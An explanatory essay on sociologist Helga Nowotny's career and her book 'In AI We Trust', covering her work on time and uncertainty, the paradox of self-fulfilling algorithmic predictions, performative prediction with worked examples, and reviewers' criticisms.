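# Helga Nowotny on predictive algorithms, trust and control

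## Nowotny's career and her earlier work on time and uncertainty

Helga Nowotny, born in Vienna in 1937, is a sociologist who studies how scientific research works and how it changes society. She is professor emerita at ETH Zurich and a former president of the European Research Council (ERC), the European Union's agency for funding basic research. Much of her recent writing is about predictive algorithms, which find patterns in past data and use them to estimate what a person or system will do next.

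Her main work on the subject is *In AI We Trust* (2021). She argues there that people turn to predictive algorithms because they want some control over an uncertain future, and that to a degree they get it. But predictions also affect how people behave in the present. When people believe a prediction and change their behaviour to fit it, they help bring about what it describes and give up part of the control they wanted. Nowotny calls this the paradox of prediction, and she fears it could lead back to a world in which people take the future as already fixed. Her argument grew out of her earlier work on how people experience time and how they deal with uncertainty, which is the source of much of what is distinctive in the book and much of what is open to dispute.

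### From criminology to the study of science

Nowotny took a doctorate in law at the University of Vienna in 1959 and then worked at the university's Institute of Criminology, which did a lot of technical and scientific expert work. In *Helga Nowotny* (2009), an interview with the political scientist Pieter Leroy, she recalled wondering how the experts who testified in court influenced the sentence, how they arrived at their opinions and what biases affected them. She had few answers, and after moving to New York she decided to study sociology.

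She received her PhD from Columbia University in 1969. She wanted to learn empirical methods from her supervisor, Paul Lazarsfeld, an émigré from Vienna, but soon concluded that methods were only tools and that the choice of question mattered more. Robert K. Merton, the founder of the sociology of science, also taught her. In 1948 Merton had coined the term "self-fulfilling prophecy" for a prediction that comes true because people believe it and act on it, and she relies heavily on that idea in the AI book.

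Back in Austria in the 1970s, she heard that the government was about to launch an information campaign on nuclear energy, and she saw a chance to study a big scientific controversy as it happened. The ministry gave her access to the data and the experts. The organisers planned to have equal numbers of experts on each side but could not find enough opponents of nuclear power. Nowotny attributed the shortage to Austria's scientific institutions, which pushed scientists towards consensus. She also thinks that the long conflict over nuclear power changed what experts meant by risk. At first they multiplied the damage by how often it would occur, but they came to accept that risk also has social dimensions. When she writes about algorithms, she similarly asks who produces a judgement about the future, inside which institution, and why other people believe it.

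Nowotny held a chair at the University of Vienna from 1987 and at ETH Zurich from 1996 to 2002. She was a founding member of the ERC in 2007 and, according to her website, its president from 2010 to 2013.

Nowotny published her memoir in English as *Future Needs Wisdom* (Chinese University of Hong Kong Press, 2024) and in German as *Zukunft braucht Weisheit* (2026), which builds on the English version. She calls the German book the record of a *Grenzwanderung*, a walk along the borders between countries, between disciplines, between universities and the EU's administration, and, throughout, along the tense border between science and society. She insists that it is not an autobiography. She wants young scientists to become "competent rebels", who question the way things are but also learn the rules. She writes that rebellion without competence does not get far under political pressure, while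 competence alone can end in irrelevance. In her view, planning makes many things easier, but life usually turns out differently. Accepting this let her live with uncertainty as the openness of the future rather than as a threat. The German science magazine Spektrum made a similar point in the headline of its review, that wisdom means embracing uncertainty. Nowotny is looking back from the end of a successful career, and she herself remarks that memory is selective.

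### What science and technology studies adds

Nowotny made her career in science and technology studies (STS), which examines how researchers work in practice and how science, technology and society shape one another. Merton had analysed the social structures that hold science together, but not the content of scientific knowledge. In *Helga Nowotny in Conversation with Elena Esposito* (2022), an interview by a sociologist who also works on algorithmic prediction, Nowotny dates the break with this approach to *Laboratory Life*, Bruno Latour and Steve Woolgar's report on their fieldwork at the Salk Institute in California. They observed a laboratory much as anthropologists observe a community, and described how its members constructed scientific facts. STS researchers have since studied scientists in funding bodies, appointment committees and public controversies.

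The field's finding that societies take up technologies selectively is especially important for the AI book. People adopt some technologies and ignore others, companies turn them into products, and the benefits never reach everyone equally. Nowotny concludes that technology alone never changes a society from outside, because economic and cultural conditions have already shaped the technology. Her earlier book *Time* gives an example. The first telephones were installed so that traders could pass on stock market prices faster, but they were not allowed in the Imperial Palace in Vienna because they made it possible to ignore protocol.

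The general idea that technology and society shape each other is hard to disagree with, but it is informative only when someone specifies who adopted what, and why. Nowotny sees a related danger in STS, which she thinks sometimes applies its favourite terms so widely that they explain nothing. In her AI book, she makes the idea of mutual shaping more specific by asking when people believe a prediction and when they discard it.

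Within the field she is probably best known for "Mode 2". She and five co-authors, among them Michael Gibbons, introduced the term in *The New Production of Knowledge* (1994) for research that starts from a practical problem. Scientists and non-scientists define the problem together, work in temporary teams across disciplines, answer to the people affected, and judge the quality of the work by more than peer review. This led to the notion of socially robust knowledge, which is scientifically reliable and also takes in the experience and demands of those who must live with its results. Policy-makers liked the book. Historians objected that such research was nothing new, and other critics found no theory in it or suspected a neoliberal programme. Nowotny told Leroy that she and her co-authors had announced an essay, in parts even a manifesto, and had never promised a history. That is a fair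 defence of the genre, but it does not answer the historians, because a claim that something is new needs a comparison with the past.

### Eigenzeit and the extended present

Nowotny published *Eigenzeit* in German in 1989, and Polity published the English edition, *Time*, in 1994. In physics, "Eigenzeit" means "proper time", the time shown by a clock that travels with a body. Relativity theory has no single clock for the whole universe, and Nowotny cites Einstein's remark that we can imagine as many clocks as we want. She uses the word for a person's own experience of time, as opposed to the time that institutions and machines set for them.

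Nowotny gives a historical explanation of why people noticed the difference between public and private time. In 1884 an international conference divided the world into twenty-four time zones, largely for the convenience of commerce, transport and armies. The telegraph, the telephone and radio then allowed people in distant places to follow the same event at nearly the same moment. When the *Titanic* sank, many ships within a hundred nautical miles heard the distress calls, and newspaper readers on both sides of the Atlantic read the story at breakfast the next morning. Public time now covered the whole earth, and people became aware that their private time ran differently. Nowotny writes that some eight hundred years ago people in a few European cities felt a strange new desire to know what time it was, and that people today want more time for themselves and "temporal sovereignty", a say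 in how their own time fits with other people's.

She returned to the subject in a lecture in Berlin, *Eigenzeit Revisited* (2015), and in an essay of the same name in *An Orderly Mess* (2017), when phones and other digital devices were already in daily use. Someone who answers a message from a friend abroad during dinner is sitting with one person and spending time with another. The friend is physically distant but digitally close, and the person across the table is briefly the reverse. In Nowotny's view, people make time themselves rather than being at the mercy of a universal clock, and she does not conclude that they are helpless against their devices.

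The other idea from the 1989 book is the extended present. For about two centuries, belief in progress had kept the present well apart from the future, which people expected to be better. Nowotny thinks this distance has largely collapsed, because science and technology produce so many new options that matters once left to the distant future have to be decided now. The present fills with these decisions and extends into the years just ahead.

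This thesis is an interpretation of cultural history, not a measured result, and it is hard to say what would count against it. Nowotny thought the COVID-19 pandemic confirmed it. She also told Esposito that speaking of an extended present is exactly the same as speaking of the future moving into the present. A thesis this flexible will fit most new technologies, but it fits predictive algorithms rather well, because a forecast puts an estimate of the future on somebody's screen today, where it can affect what they do next.

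In the introduction to the AI book, Nowotny explains what she took from this work. She wanted to know how daily contact with AI is again changing how people experience time, and how it affects the time they spend with each other. She also asks whether a "digital time" now exists alongside physical, biological and social time and, if so, how people are to coordinate them all.

### The cunning of uncertainty

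Polity published *The Cunning of Uncertainty* in autumn 2015, although some references, including Nowotny's own, give 2016. The title recalls the philosopher Hegel's "cunning of reason", but Nowotny told the news service Science|Business in *Uncertainty?* (2015) that the idea goes back further, to the Greek *metis*. The cunning is a metaphor for the way events upset plans and the advantages people often find in the upset afterwards. In the review *The Cunning of Uncertainty, by Helga Nowotny* (2015), the architect Flora Samuel noted that the book opens with the reminder that "it could be otherwise". *The cunning of uncertainty* (2017), a review in the journal *Public Understanding of Science*, summarises the book's main argument, which is that uncertainty is a resource for dealing with the present and future rather than a problem.

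For Nowotny, "embracing uncertainty" partly means being honest about the limits of knowledge. Politicians and the public want to hear whether a substance causes cancer, yes or no, but a scientist can very rarely say more than "yes, under the following conditions". She thinks researchers should give that answer openly and admit that even well-tested knowledge is provisional. She also worries about the political effects of fear. Frightened people retreat and stop considering alternatives, so whoever spreads fear closes off the future for them. Nowotny still welcomes the way science has extended what people can predict, but she adds that even the best models have limits.

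She is less careful about probability. She told Esposito that doctors often cannot explain to patients what a probability means, and that probabilities can never provide any information about one individual, although algorithms seem to do so. Taken literally, the second claim goes too far, because a patient with a 90 per cent risk has good reason to act differently from one with a 10 per cent risk. It would be more accurate to say that the number describes what happened to people with similar data, and that people can easily forget this when a message is addressed to one person.

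Basic research depends on uncertainty because researchers who knew the result in advance would find nothing new. Nowotny's favourite example is satellite navigation, which would not work without Einstein's theory of relativity, for which, she says, he received no funding. When her interviewer brought up the Manhattan Project, which achieved a planned goal, she replied that building the bomb was engineering, where people know exactly what they want and which constraints they have to overcome. The distinction is reasonable, but it narrows her claim, since much of what governments plan is engineering in this sense. The Einstein example was also picked after the event, so a funder cannot learn from it how often open-ended research leads nowhere. Her request to funders is fairly modest, since she accepts that short-term impact has its place and wants them to look further ahead as well.

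The ERC put her ideas about uncertainty to a practical test. It funds projects that researchers propose themselves, judges them only on scientific excellence, and does not ask for predictions of economic impact. She told Science|Business that in its first years a culture of trust and a culture of control were in constant struggle. Both words return in the title of her AI book, but the book deals with a different kind of trust. A funder who trusts researchers accepts not knowing the outcome, whereas people who trust a predictive algorithm mostly hope to escape that uncertainty. Nowotny observes that they feel relieved even when the forecast is unfavourable, because at least they know what will happen.

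In the AI book, Nowotny takes up a question from her work on uncertainty: how can people use knowledge from computer models to manage old and new uncertainties and to make societies more resilient? These models now give glimpses of how complex systems behave, and in principle they can identify tipping points, at which a system changes its state or collapses.

Nowotny's interest in time and uncertainty had long allowed her to connect research findings with her own experience. When she turned to climate change and digitalisation, she could no longer find such links, because these changes were happening on a global scale while her own life went on much as before. She found the connection again in prediction. The systems that researchers try to forecast are often non-linear, which means that a small change can have disproportionately large effects, and few people find their behaviour intuitive.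 But a forecast can reach one person as a message about their health or their next purchase. Nowotny suspects that this is why people so easily trust a predictive algorithm while distrusting the digital system behind it, which seems impersonal.

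## How predictions change behaviour: the central argument of 2020 and 2021

Nowotny presented the argument in a lecture in Uppsala in February 2020, developed it in *In AI We Trust*, and summarised it in several short pieces after the book appeared. She begins with the technology that made personal forecasts possible and ends with a change in how people think about the future. The first part is mostly uncontroversial, but her later claims, about what people do with forecasts, rely more on observation than on measurement.

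### A forecast about one person

Scientists have long used predictions to test their theories, and early electronic computers were also used for science. In *Between the mud and the sky*, the opening part of the book's first chapter, Nowotny recalls that the first problem engineers ran on the American computer ENIAC, in 1945, was a calculation for the hydrogen bomb. In this century, large collections of data, learning algorithms and vast computing power were combined, and prediction spread far beyond science. In *On our power to fulfil the prophecies of predictive algorithms*, an overview of the book, Nowotny lists American courts, insurers, health services, unemployment offices and schools among the institutions that now use predictions to sort people. These institutions hope to save money and avoid the inconsistencies of human judgement.

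Older statistics described groups, whereas predictive algorithms make forecasts about individuals. Elena Esposito and two colleagues illustrate the difference with an example from the data analyst Eric Siegel. A conventional forecast estimates how many ice cream cones people in Nebraska will buy next month, while a predictive algorithm identifies the Nebraskans most likely to be holding one. Nowotny thinks this focus on the individual is a large part of the algorithms' appeal. Like Esposito, she compares them to oracles, which people once consulted about their own fate.

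Esposito, Hofmann and Coloni (2024), in *Can a Predicted Future Still Be an Open Future?*, give the fullest version of the comparison between predictive algorithms and oracles. An oracle's answer could help bring about the event it foretold, as when Oedipus met his fate by trying to escape it. The answer concerned a single case, such as whether to start a battle tomorrow, and nobody expected to understand how the diviner had reached it. Similarly, an online shop may recommend a product to one customer before she has thought of buying it. If she buys it, the prediction has come true partly because the shop made it, and perhaps not even the programmers can explain why the algorithm chose that product.

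A shop's recommendations differ from divination in what happens when the customer does not buy. The shop records the refusal and uses it to improve the next recommendation. Anyone with access to the records can count how often the algorithm was right, which few who consulted the oracle at Delphi could do. The similarity helps to explain why people find personal forecasts attractive, but it doesn't show that the forecasts are as unreliable as divination.

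### Why people believe it

In her essay of October 2021, Nowotny points out that the most impressive successes of predictive algorithms came in well-defined fields with clear rules, such as chess, Go and some kinds of medical diagnosis. When algorithms predict social behaviour, she thinks, people start to see them differently. The mathematics makes a forecast look objective. Even experts often cannot tell what happens inside the algorithm, and people take this as a sign of superior knowledge rather than a reason for caution. They come to feel that the algorithm knows them better than they know themselves. Someone who learns of a raised risk of a disease then expects to get it, and forgets that the forecast was only a probability.

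In Nowotny's account, people feel relief even at bad forecasts because they want certainty more than good news. In a passage of the introduction that also appears in the book's Spanish edition, *La fe en la inteligencia artificial* (2022), she observes that people take their cue from others, especially when something unexpected or threatening happens. If many people follow the same forecasts, each has more reason to follow them. She compares the result to flying blind through fog on autopilot. This is the illusion of control, the mistaken belief that having a prediction of something means controlling it.

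Nowotny suggests that people trust a prediction because it reaches them personally, and distrust "the system" because it seems impersonal. This is plausible, but other explanations fit equally well. A personal forecast often concerns something close at hand that the recipient can easily act on, whereas few people can do anything about "the system". Her account also has difficulty explaining trust in weather forecasts, which come from models of a non-linear system and address nobody in particular, yet most people plan their day by them. People can check every evening whether the forecast was right, and this frequent feedback may matter more to trust than a personal tone.

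Nowotny cites no experiments on this in either the introduction or the essay, so her claims about belief are best read as hypotheses. They probably hold much more for some people and some forecasts than for others; many smokers, for example, know their risk quite well and keep smoking.

### From belief to a closed future

Nowotny's argument builds on the sociological concept of the self-fulfilling prophecy. Merton based it on a 1928 claim by W. I. Thomas and Dorothy Swaine Thomas that if people define situations as real, the situations are real in their consequences. Nowotny adds the idea of performativity, the power of a prediction or description to bring about what it states, which goes back to the philosopher J. L. Austin's work on utterances that perform an action. For example, a registrar marries a couple by pronouncing them married. An algorithm lacks the registrar's legal authority,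 so its forecast can bring about what it states only if people or institutions act on it. Nowotny thinks they increasingly do, and that digital technology lets self-fulfilling prophecies affect many more people at once.

Nowotny worries most about how predictions affect people's idea of the future. She follows the German historian Reinhart Koselleck, who argued that between about 1750 and 1850 Europeans came to see the future as open. Before that, people expected the future to resemble the past, so they could look to history to learn what to do. As their expectations moved further from their experience, the past stopped being a reliable guide, but people could also plan and shape a future that was still unknown. Nowotny told Esposito that the idea of an open future was one of humanity's greatest social inventions. For most of history, she says, people had believed that gods or fate had already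 decided what would happen. She fears that as self-fulfilling prophecies multiply, the future will again appear fixed and people will stop imagining alternatives.

This step is somewhat odd. If a forecast comes true because people believed it, a different forecast would have led to a different result, so the future was not fixed. Nowotny can only mean that it would *appear* fixed to people who do not notice their own part in the outcome, and she says so in her more careful passages. The historical contrast is also less sharp than she makes it. Esposito and colleagues mention Babylonian rituals intended to change a fate that diviners had foretold, and the people who performed them plainly did not think that fate was settled.

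Esposito and colleagues go further and argue that algorithmic prediction is compatible with an open future. Their main case is cancer medicine. A "predictive biomarker", such as a mutation in a tumour, indicates that a particular drug is likely to work if the doctor prescribes it, not how the disease will develop. Such a prediction is about what people can make happen, and its value lies in how quickly they can correct it when things turn out differently. This seems right, and it defeats the strong version of Nowotny's fear. But the doctor and the patient want the same thing and can discuss the alternatives. Online customers usually don't know which options the company left out, and Nowotny's complaint that people seldom ask who designed their options, and how, still applies to them.

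Sun-ha Hong reaches a conclusion close to Nowotny's through a different argument. In *Predictions Without Futures*, Hong (2022) argues that belief in supposedly neutral technological change has taken over the modern promise of a future that people can plan, and that the futures on offer have become closed and alike. This argument concerns large promises about technology, so it could hold even if personal forecasts changed nobody's behaviour.

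### Prediction without understanding

Nowotny also insists that predicting something is different from understanding it. The algorithms she has in mind find regularities in past data. An algorithm may learn that people who buy certain goods tend to fall behind on their debts, but unless someone knows why, nobody can tell what would happen if those people bought other goods. Nowotny takes this point from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, who holds that real intelligence includes reasoning about causes and about what would have happened otherwise. She connects it with democracy, because officials can answer for a decision only if they can explain what led to it, and they can't do that if they simply follow a score.

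The distinction is a good one, but it separates algorithms from people less clearly than she suggests. A company can find out what effects its recommendations have by varying them at random. It can do this without telling its customers, so it may understand its influence on them much better than they do.

Self-fulfilling forecasts make the gap between prediction and understanding harder to see. A forecast may come true because the forecaster understood the situation or because the forecast changed it, and the record of correct forecasts looks the same in both cases.

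### Three ways a prediction can come true

Nowotny tends to treat performativity as one process, in which people believe a prediction and conform to it. At least two other processes can make a prediction look right regardless of what people believe.

A prediction can change behaviour through belief, as when a student gives up studying because he hears that an algorithm predicts he will fail. For this to happen, he has to know about the prediction and take it seriously.

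In other cases an institution's decision changes the outcome. Suppose a bank's algorithm rates an applicant as likely to default, and the bank therefore charges her a higher interest rate. The higher monthly payments make default more likely. The prediction can come true even if she thinks the rating is nonsense or never learns that it exists. Nowotny mentions institutions that align themselves with predictions without noticing the side effects, but most of her psychology of trust is irrelevant to this borrower, because the trust that matters here is that of the people who work at the bank.

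A prediction can also change the data. If the police send more patrols to streets where an algorithm predicts crime, they will record more offences there, even if other streets have just as much crime. The new records seem to confirm the prediction, although crime may not have changed. Similarly, a bank that rejects a loan applicant never finds out whether he would have repaid.

A general finding that predictions influence behaviour would not distinguish between these processes, so researchers would need different evidence for each. They could study belief by varying what people hear about themselves, and institutional decisions by comparing similar applicants who received different terms. For policing, they would need a count of crime that does not depend on where police patrolled.

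### A worked example

The following numbers are only illustrative. Suppose an agency announces that a share *p* of households will install solar panels this year, and that some households like to do what others are doing. The share that actually installs them is

0.10 + 0.6*p*.

If the agency announces 10%, the result is 16%. If it announces 16% the next year, the result is 19.6%, and announcing 19.6% the year after that leads to 21.8%. If the agency keeps announcing the latest result, the numbers settle at 25%, because a forecast of 25% produces a result of 25%. From then on the forecast is right every year. Nobody who looked only at the agency's record would guess that its announcements affected the result, although an announcement of zero would have led to only 10%.

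Now suppose that a health agency warns that a share *p* of residents will catch an infection, and that people take precautions when they hear this. The share that falls ill is

0.6 − 0.5*p*.

When a warning predicts that 60% of residents will fall ill, only 30% do. With no warning (*p* = 0), 60% would have. The forecast is wrong because people believe it and act against it, and by doing so they gain control over the future. Nowotny accepts that predictions can give people back some control, but her paradox is mostly about people who conform to predictions, and she says much less about people who act against them.

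Even here an accurate forecast exists, because if the agency announces 40%, then 40% fall ill. Two papers of 1954, Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani's *The Predictability of Social Events* and one by Herbert Simon on election forecasts, showed that there is always an accurate forecast if the public's reaction changes smoothly with the announcement. Many people had thought that a published forecast must falsify itself if the public reacts to it. But an announcement of 0% cannot be too high and one of 100% cannot be too low, so at some figure in that range the announcement and the result must be equal. The forecaster still has to find that figure, which requires knowing how people will react. If the result were always 100% minus the announced figure, the accurate forecast would be 50%, but an agency that started at 60% and kept announcing the latest result would alternate between 40% and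 60% forever.

Juan Perdomo and colleagues brought the problem into machine learning in *Performative Prediction* (2020). They call a model "performatively stable" if no other model has a lower expected error on the data that arise when that model is in use. Retraining on those data then gives the same model. They proved that repeated retraining leads to a stable model if the measure of error is well behaved and the model does not affect the data too strongly. In the solar example, 25% is the stable point.

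A stable forecast does not always have the smallest error, because a forecaster with enough influence can reduce its error by changing people's behaviour as well as by understanding it. This part of the theory comes closest to Nowotny's concern. Suppose the solar agency applies its forecast to each household, counting 1 if the household installs panels and 0 if it does not, and measures its error as the average squared difference between forecast and outcome. At the stable forecast of 25%, the error is 0.1875. If the agency announces 0% instead, only 10% of households install panels and the error falls to 0.10. The agency has reduced its error by making households more alike, and therefore easier to predict.

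### What researchers have measured

Some of the clearest figures on how large such effects are in practice come from online search, where a company predicts which results or advertisements people will click and orders them accordingly. *Performative Power* (2022) defines a measure of how far a company can change people's behaviour through its algorithm, and applies it to a study of search advertising by Sridhar Narayanan and Kirthi Kalyanam (2015). They compared ads that had narrowly won the top position with ads that had narrowly missed it, so that the ads themselves were similar. Ads in second place received about 0.0233 clicks per display, and the top position added 0.0048, an increase of 21%.

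Of a thousand people who see the ad, about 23 click on it in second place and 28 in first place, which is a large advantage for an advertiser but a small change for the public. The figure is a lower bound on the company's power, since it covers only one small change in the ranking. It also depends on the assumption that one user's clicks do not affect another's, and the study was observational. *Performative Prediction* (2023), a survey that shares its title with the 2020 paper, describes a stronger design from 2024, in which researchers used a browser extension to randomly vary the position of search results and measured the effect on clicks.

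These studies support the general idea that predictive systems shape the behaviour they predict, but not Nowotny's explanation of how. The people who clicked had received no forecast about themselves, and there is no sign that they thought the algorithm had special knowledge. They mostly saw what was at the top of the page, so in this case the influence came from the company's decision about where to put things.

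### The warnings nobody heeded

Nowotny's discussion of COVID-19 shows that people do not always follow predictions. Experts had long expected another pandemic, though they could not know when or where it would begin. Nowotny points out that they needed no predictive algorithm for this, because epidemiological models and ordinary statistical reasoning were enough. Yet governments were unprepared. She concludes that people fail to act on knowledge when they do not want to know, or can find reasons for doing nothing, and that predictions must always be seen in context.

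Preparations hardly changed in response to these warnings, so in the terms of the worked example the reaction was close to zero. One explanation is her distinction between the personal and the impersonal, since the warnings concerned whole societies and gave no date. Money and politics would also explain it. Preparing for a pandemic is expensive, and a government that prepares well may have no visible results before the next election. By contrast, a shop that predicts a purchase earns money when the customer acts on the recommendation, and it can let the customer buy with one click.

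Once the virus was spreading, governments and the public paid far more attention to forecasts. Researchers rushed whatever data they had into simulation models, and Nowotny notes that poor data made some of the models much less useful. The forecasts were also hard to judge afterwards because people had acted on them. If people stayed at home because a model showed hospitals filling up, and the hospitals then did not fill up, the model might have been wrong, or staying at home might have prevented it.

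## Living with digital machines: the rest of the book, its remedies and its critics

The paradox of prediction concerns forecasts and the people who receive them. In the other four chapters of *In AI We Trust*, Nowotny asks more generally how people live with digital machines and how they could keep some control over those machines. Reviewers disagree about whether her remedies are specific enough.

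### The mirror world

Nowotny's "mirror world" is a digital copy of people, places and things, built from data, that people interact with. The data come from smart devices, tracking chips, games and social media. In *AI as an Agent of Change* (2023), a report for Belgium's Flemish academy of sciences and arts, Nowotny adds the sensors in cameras and satellites. She points out that, with enough data, even people who do not use social media can be identified. The copy is often useful, and drivers rely on it when they avoid a traffic jam shown on a map.

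Nowotny's main worry in this chapter is identity. In *Reboot AI with human values*, an October 2021 review for *Nature*, Reema Patel highlights her remark that people can no longer be sure whether they are looking at their authentic self or a fabricated one. Patel connects this with news reports from the previous month about research on the harm that image-sharing sites do to teenage girls' mental health. That may be a different problem, because a girl can feel worse when other people's photographs look better than hers and still have no doubt about which self is her own.

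It also matters whether people see their digital copies. They create their own social media profiles and look at them every day, so the profiles can make them anxious about who they are. A hidden credit rating cannot cause that anxiety, though it may harm them in other ways. A right to inspect and correct the rating would help with those harms.

### The broken story of progress

The third chapter is about the belief, dating from the Enlightenment, that science and technology will keep making life better. Nowotny draws on the historian Yuval Harari and the economist Robert Shiller for the idea that such stories are contagious. People who believed this one first hoped for enough to live on, and later for a perfect body, a sharper mind and a much longer life. She now considers the story broken, because its believers cannot change direction when they meet problems such as the destruction of the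 natural environment. It also came with a promise of control, which Nowotny sees in the overconfidence of modern planners.

As an example, she asks what progress means to working-class men in the United States if half of them earn less than their fathers did at the same age. This is a good question about how a society shares its gains, but growth damages the environment even where everyone shares in it. Higher taxes on the rich might help those men without reducing that damage. In the 2023 report, Nowotny cites the economic historian Carlota Perez, who found that earlier technological shifts quickly concentrated wealth in a few hands and that governments eventually had to step in. If Perez is right, technology never produced the promised progress by itself.

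Nowotny proposes turning control into care. Galina Limorenko, who interviewed her for the New Books Network, describes AI's monitoring of what people do as both a threat of surveillance and an opportunity for them to take back control and make it into care. Suppose a sensor in an elderly man's flat registers how often he gets up at night. His daughter could use the data to notice that he is ill, but she could also use it to push him into a nursing home he does not want, and an insurer could use it to raise his premium. Whether the monitoring is care depends on who receives the data, what they may do with it and whether he can switch the sensor off.

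The proposal therefore needs rules about data, and Nowotny partly supplies them. Patel reports that Nowotny wants people to treat data as a social good rather than a commodity that someone can keep others from using. Nowotny also warns in her 2023 report that public health systems can become dependent on technology companies for a long time if they sign contracts to exchange data for AI services.

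### Why the future needs wisdom

The title of the fourth chapter, "Future Needs Wisdom", is the last line of a haiku by Nowotny. At a conference on the future of AI, the organisers used an algorithm to divide the participants into diverse groups and an AI to write a haiku for each group. Nowotny did not like her group's haiku, so she wrote her own on the plane home. She later gave her memoir the same title as the chapter.

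In *Wisdom is what our future needs* (2026), a Complexity Science Hub interview about the German memoir, Nowotny says that wisdom means being open to experience, approaching knowledge from different perspectives, being prepared for unexpected change and thinking far ahead. *Das Dilemma mit der Zukunft* (2023), Astrid Mager's review of the German edition of the AI book, describes Nowotny's call for "cathedral thinking", named after the medieval builders who planned beyond the next generation. Nowotny thinks that climate change in particular requires it.

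All this describes an attitude, which is hard to detect from the outside. Nowotny is more specific about what wisdom rules out. One of the chapter's headings describes ethics as "more than a checklist", meaning that developers cannot make a system ethical by ticking off principles. This holds for systems whose purpose is disputed. It is less convincing for dangers that engineers already understand, because much of the work of regulating them consists of checklists. In the German edition, *Die KI sei mit euch*, for which she wrote a new preface in 2023, Nowotny recalls how societies made industrial machines, air travel and medicines reasonably safe through regulations, approval procedures and inspections, which they had to keep improving.

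The chapter's last part is about the lure of the Leviathan. In *Leviathan* (1651), Thomas Hobbes argued that people should submit to an all-powerful ruler because life without one would be a war of everyone against everyone. An automated Leviathan would be a government that people obey because its algorithms seem efficient and impartial. Nowotny writes that states began using statistics in the eighteenth century to govern growing populations, sorting people by age, sex, origin and religion, and that trust in numbers has shaped public administration since then.

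One of her modern examples is an algorithm of the Austrian employment service (AMS), which sorted jobseekers into three groups that received different support. Mager, who has studied the system, writes that it led to discrimination against women and people with health problems, among others. Courts and parliaments can overrule an employment office, unlike Hobbes's ruler. But they are less likely to do so if a score looks objective and nobody thinks of it as a political decision.

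Patel points out that any such system faces a difficulty because its designers must state explicitly how much of one aim they would give up for another, whereas politicians often settle a dispute with a vague formula that leaves this unsaid. Suppose, purely for illustration, that an employment office has 100 training places. Training raises the chance of finding work from 50% to 70% for jobseekers in group A, and from 10% to 20% for those in group B. If all the places go to A, about 20 more people find jobs, and if they all go to B, about 10 more do. A minister can promise that the scheme will be both efficient and fair, but an algorithm that maximises the number of jobs will give every place to A unless someone specifies that a job for a person in B counts at least twice as much.

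Nowotny wants AI research to embrace ambiguity, and another reviewer, Noreen Herzfeld of St. John's School of Theology and Seminary in Minnesota, asks how a program could do that without losing its usefulness. In the example, the program needs a definite number, but the people who choose it can argue about it in public and change it later, so ambiguity remains in the politics around the system. However, parties that could agree on "efficient and fair" may never agree on a number. Patel mentions the furore in Britain in 2020 over an algorithm that predicted pupils' exam results from past data.

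Nowotny also wants developers to draw on the humanities and on cultural heritage, and Herzfeld asks whose heritage that would be. Herzfeld overstates her case when she writes that most current programs learn only from English text. Large language models learn from many languages, although English dominates. Nowotny raises much the same question in her 2023 preface, where she asks which human values should serve as a binding compass, and for whom, but she does not answer it directly. The best reply comes from her earlier work on socially robust knowledge, which suggests that the people who must live with a system should have a say in its values. That could work for an Austrian employment office. It is much harder to apply to a chatbot, because its users live in a hundred countries and have no common heritage or parliament.

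Patel praises Nowotny for raising provocative questions without becoming too prescriptive. Herzfeld criticizes the same feature of the book, calling the remedy vague and finding little alternative to the checklists Nowotny rejects. This lack of prescription probably does no harm to a reader who wants to think about AI, but an official deciding whether to buy a system like the Austrian one will find few criteria in the book.

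### The pandemic and self-domestication

Nowotny wrote most of the book before COVID-19, and its last chapter is about what the pandemic changed. In the chapter's title, BC stands for "before COVID-19" and AD for "after domestication". Work was literally domesticated when it moved into people's homes. In her overview of the book, Nowotny describes digital technology as a lifeline for isolated people that also gave them a foretaste of a world with very little physical contact, in which the body's need for company goes unmet.

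Nowotny then discusses "self-domestication". She thinks people who trust algorithms and let them determine their behaviour are taming themselves and may lose their critical judgement. Biologists use the same word for the hypothesis that early humans became less aggressive over many generations because tamer individuals had more offspring. Getting used to new software involves no such evolutionary change, so Nowotny's version is best understood as a metaphor for habit.

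The metaphor covers very different cases. A job applicant who fills her CV with the words she expects the employer's screening software to look for has adapted to a machine, but she needed judgement to do it. A driver who has followed a navigation system for years and can no longer find the way without it has lost a skill. Nowotny fears the kind of loss the driver has suffered, and to test that fear researchers would have to measure what people can still do when the machine is switched off.

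Herzfeld finds that the chapter reads like an appendix until its last few pages. That seems fair. People worked from home because of a virus, and they mostly needed video calls and shared documents, which have little to do with prediction.

### Co-evolution and the printing press

Nowotny uses the broader term co-evolution for the way people and their machines keep changing each other. In biology, the word describes species that shape each other's evolution, such as flowers and the insects that pollinate them. Machines do not reproduce, so their side of the change is cultural and comes mainly from science and technology. The process has no fixed end, and she leaves open whether it will lead to a symbiosis.

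In the 2023 report, Nowotny puts this idea in historical context, starting with Elizabeth Eisenstein's classic study *The Printing Press as an Agent of Change*. Printing allowed scattered readers to see identical maps and diagrams at the same time, and it contributed to the Reformation and to modern science. Yet printers in China were already using woodblocks in the ninth century, and Koreans invented movable metal type well before Gutenberg. Nowotny concludes that the European changes also required investors, readers, workshops and suitable institutions.

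Nowotny sees AI as the latest step in a long history of "outsourcing" knowledge. Writing let people store on clay and papyrus what they had previously kept in their heads, and Plato complained that their memories would suffer. Printing then spread knowledge much more widely. With generative AI, which produces text and images, people have begun to outsource the production of knowledge as well. Printing also helped to standardise languages and strengthened the nation state, whereas AI concentrates economic power in a few international companies that states find hard to control.

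The comparison with the printing press supports her view that nobody can work out a technology's effects from the technology alone. It is less helpful for understanding what is newest about AI, which can write text as well as reproduce it. Nowotny accepts that the differences are stark and thinks history is useful here mainly because it makes people look harder at what has changed.

### Who is the agent?

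Nowotny defines agency as "the ability to actively interact with one's environment". She argues that AI, like the printing press, is an agent only in the sense that people delegate and attribute agency to it.

These statements don't fit together well. By her definition, a program that steers a drone around obstacles is an agent, whatever anyone believes about it. Delegating agency is also very different from attributing it. Someone who scolds a coffee machine attributes intentions to it without changing what it does. A bank that lets a program approve loans has given it real power, even if everyone at the bank thinks of it as a calculator. Her claim works better with another definition she mentions, on which agents make their own decisions and take responsibility for them, since the bank, not the program, has to answer for the loans.

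Attributing agency to a machine can still harm the person who does it. Nowotny borrows the philosopher Daniel Dennett's explanation that people predict what a thing will do by treating it as if it had beliefs and desires. This is harmless with a coffee machine but can be dangerous with a program designed to talk like a person. She cites a man in Belgium who took his own life after long conversations with a "therapeutic" chatbot, and thinks that attributing agency to the chatbot apparently contributed to his death. A single case cannot show how much it contributed or how often this happens.

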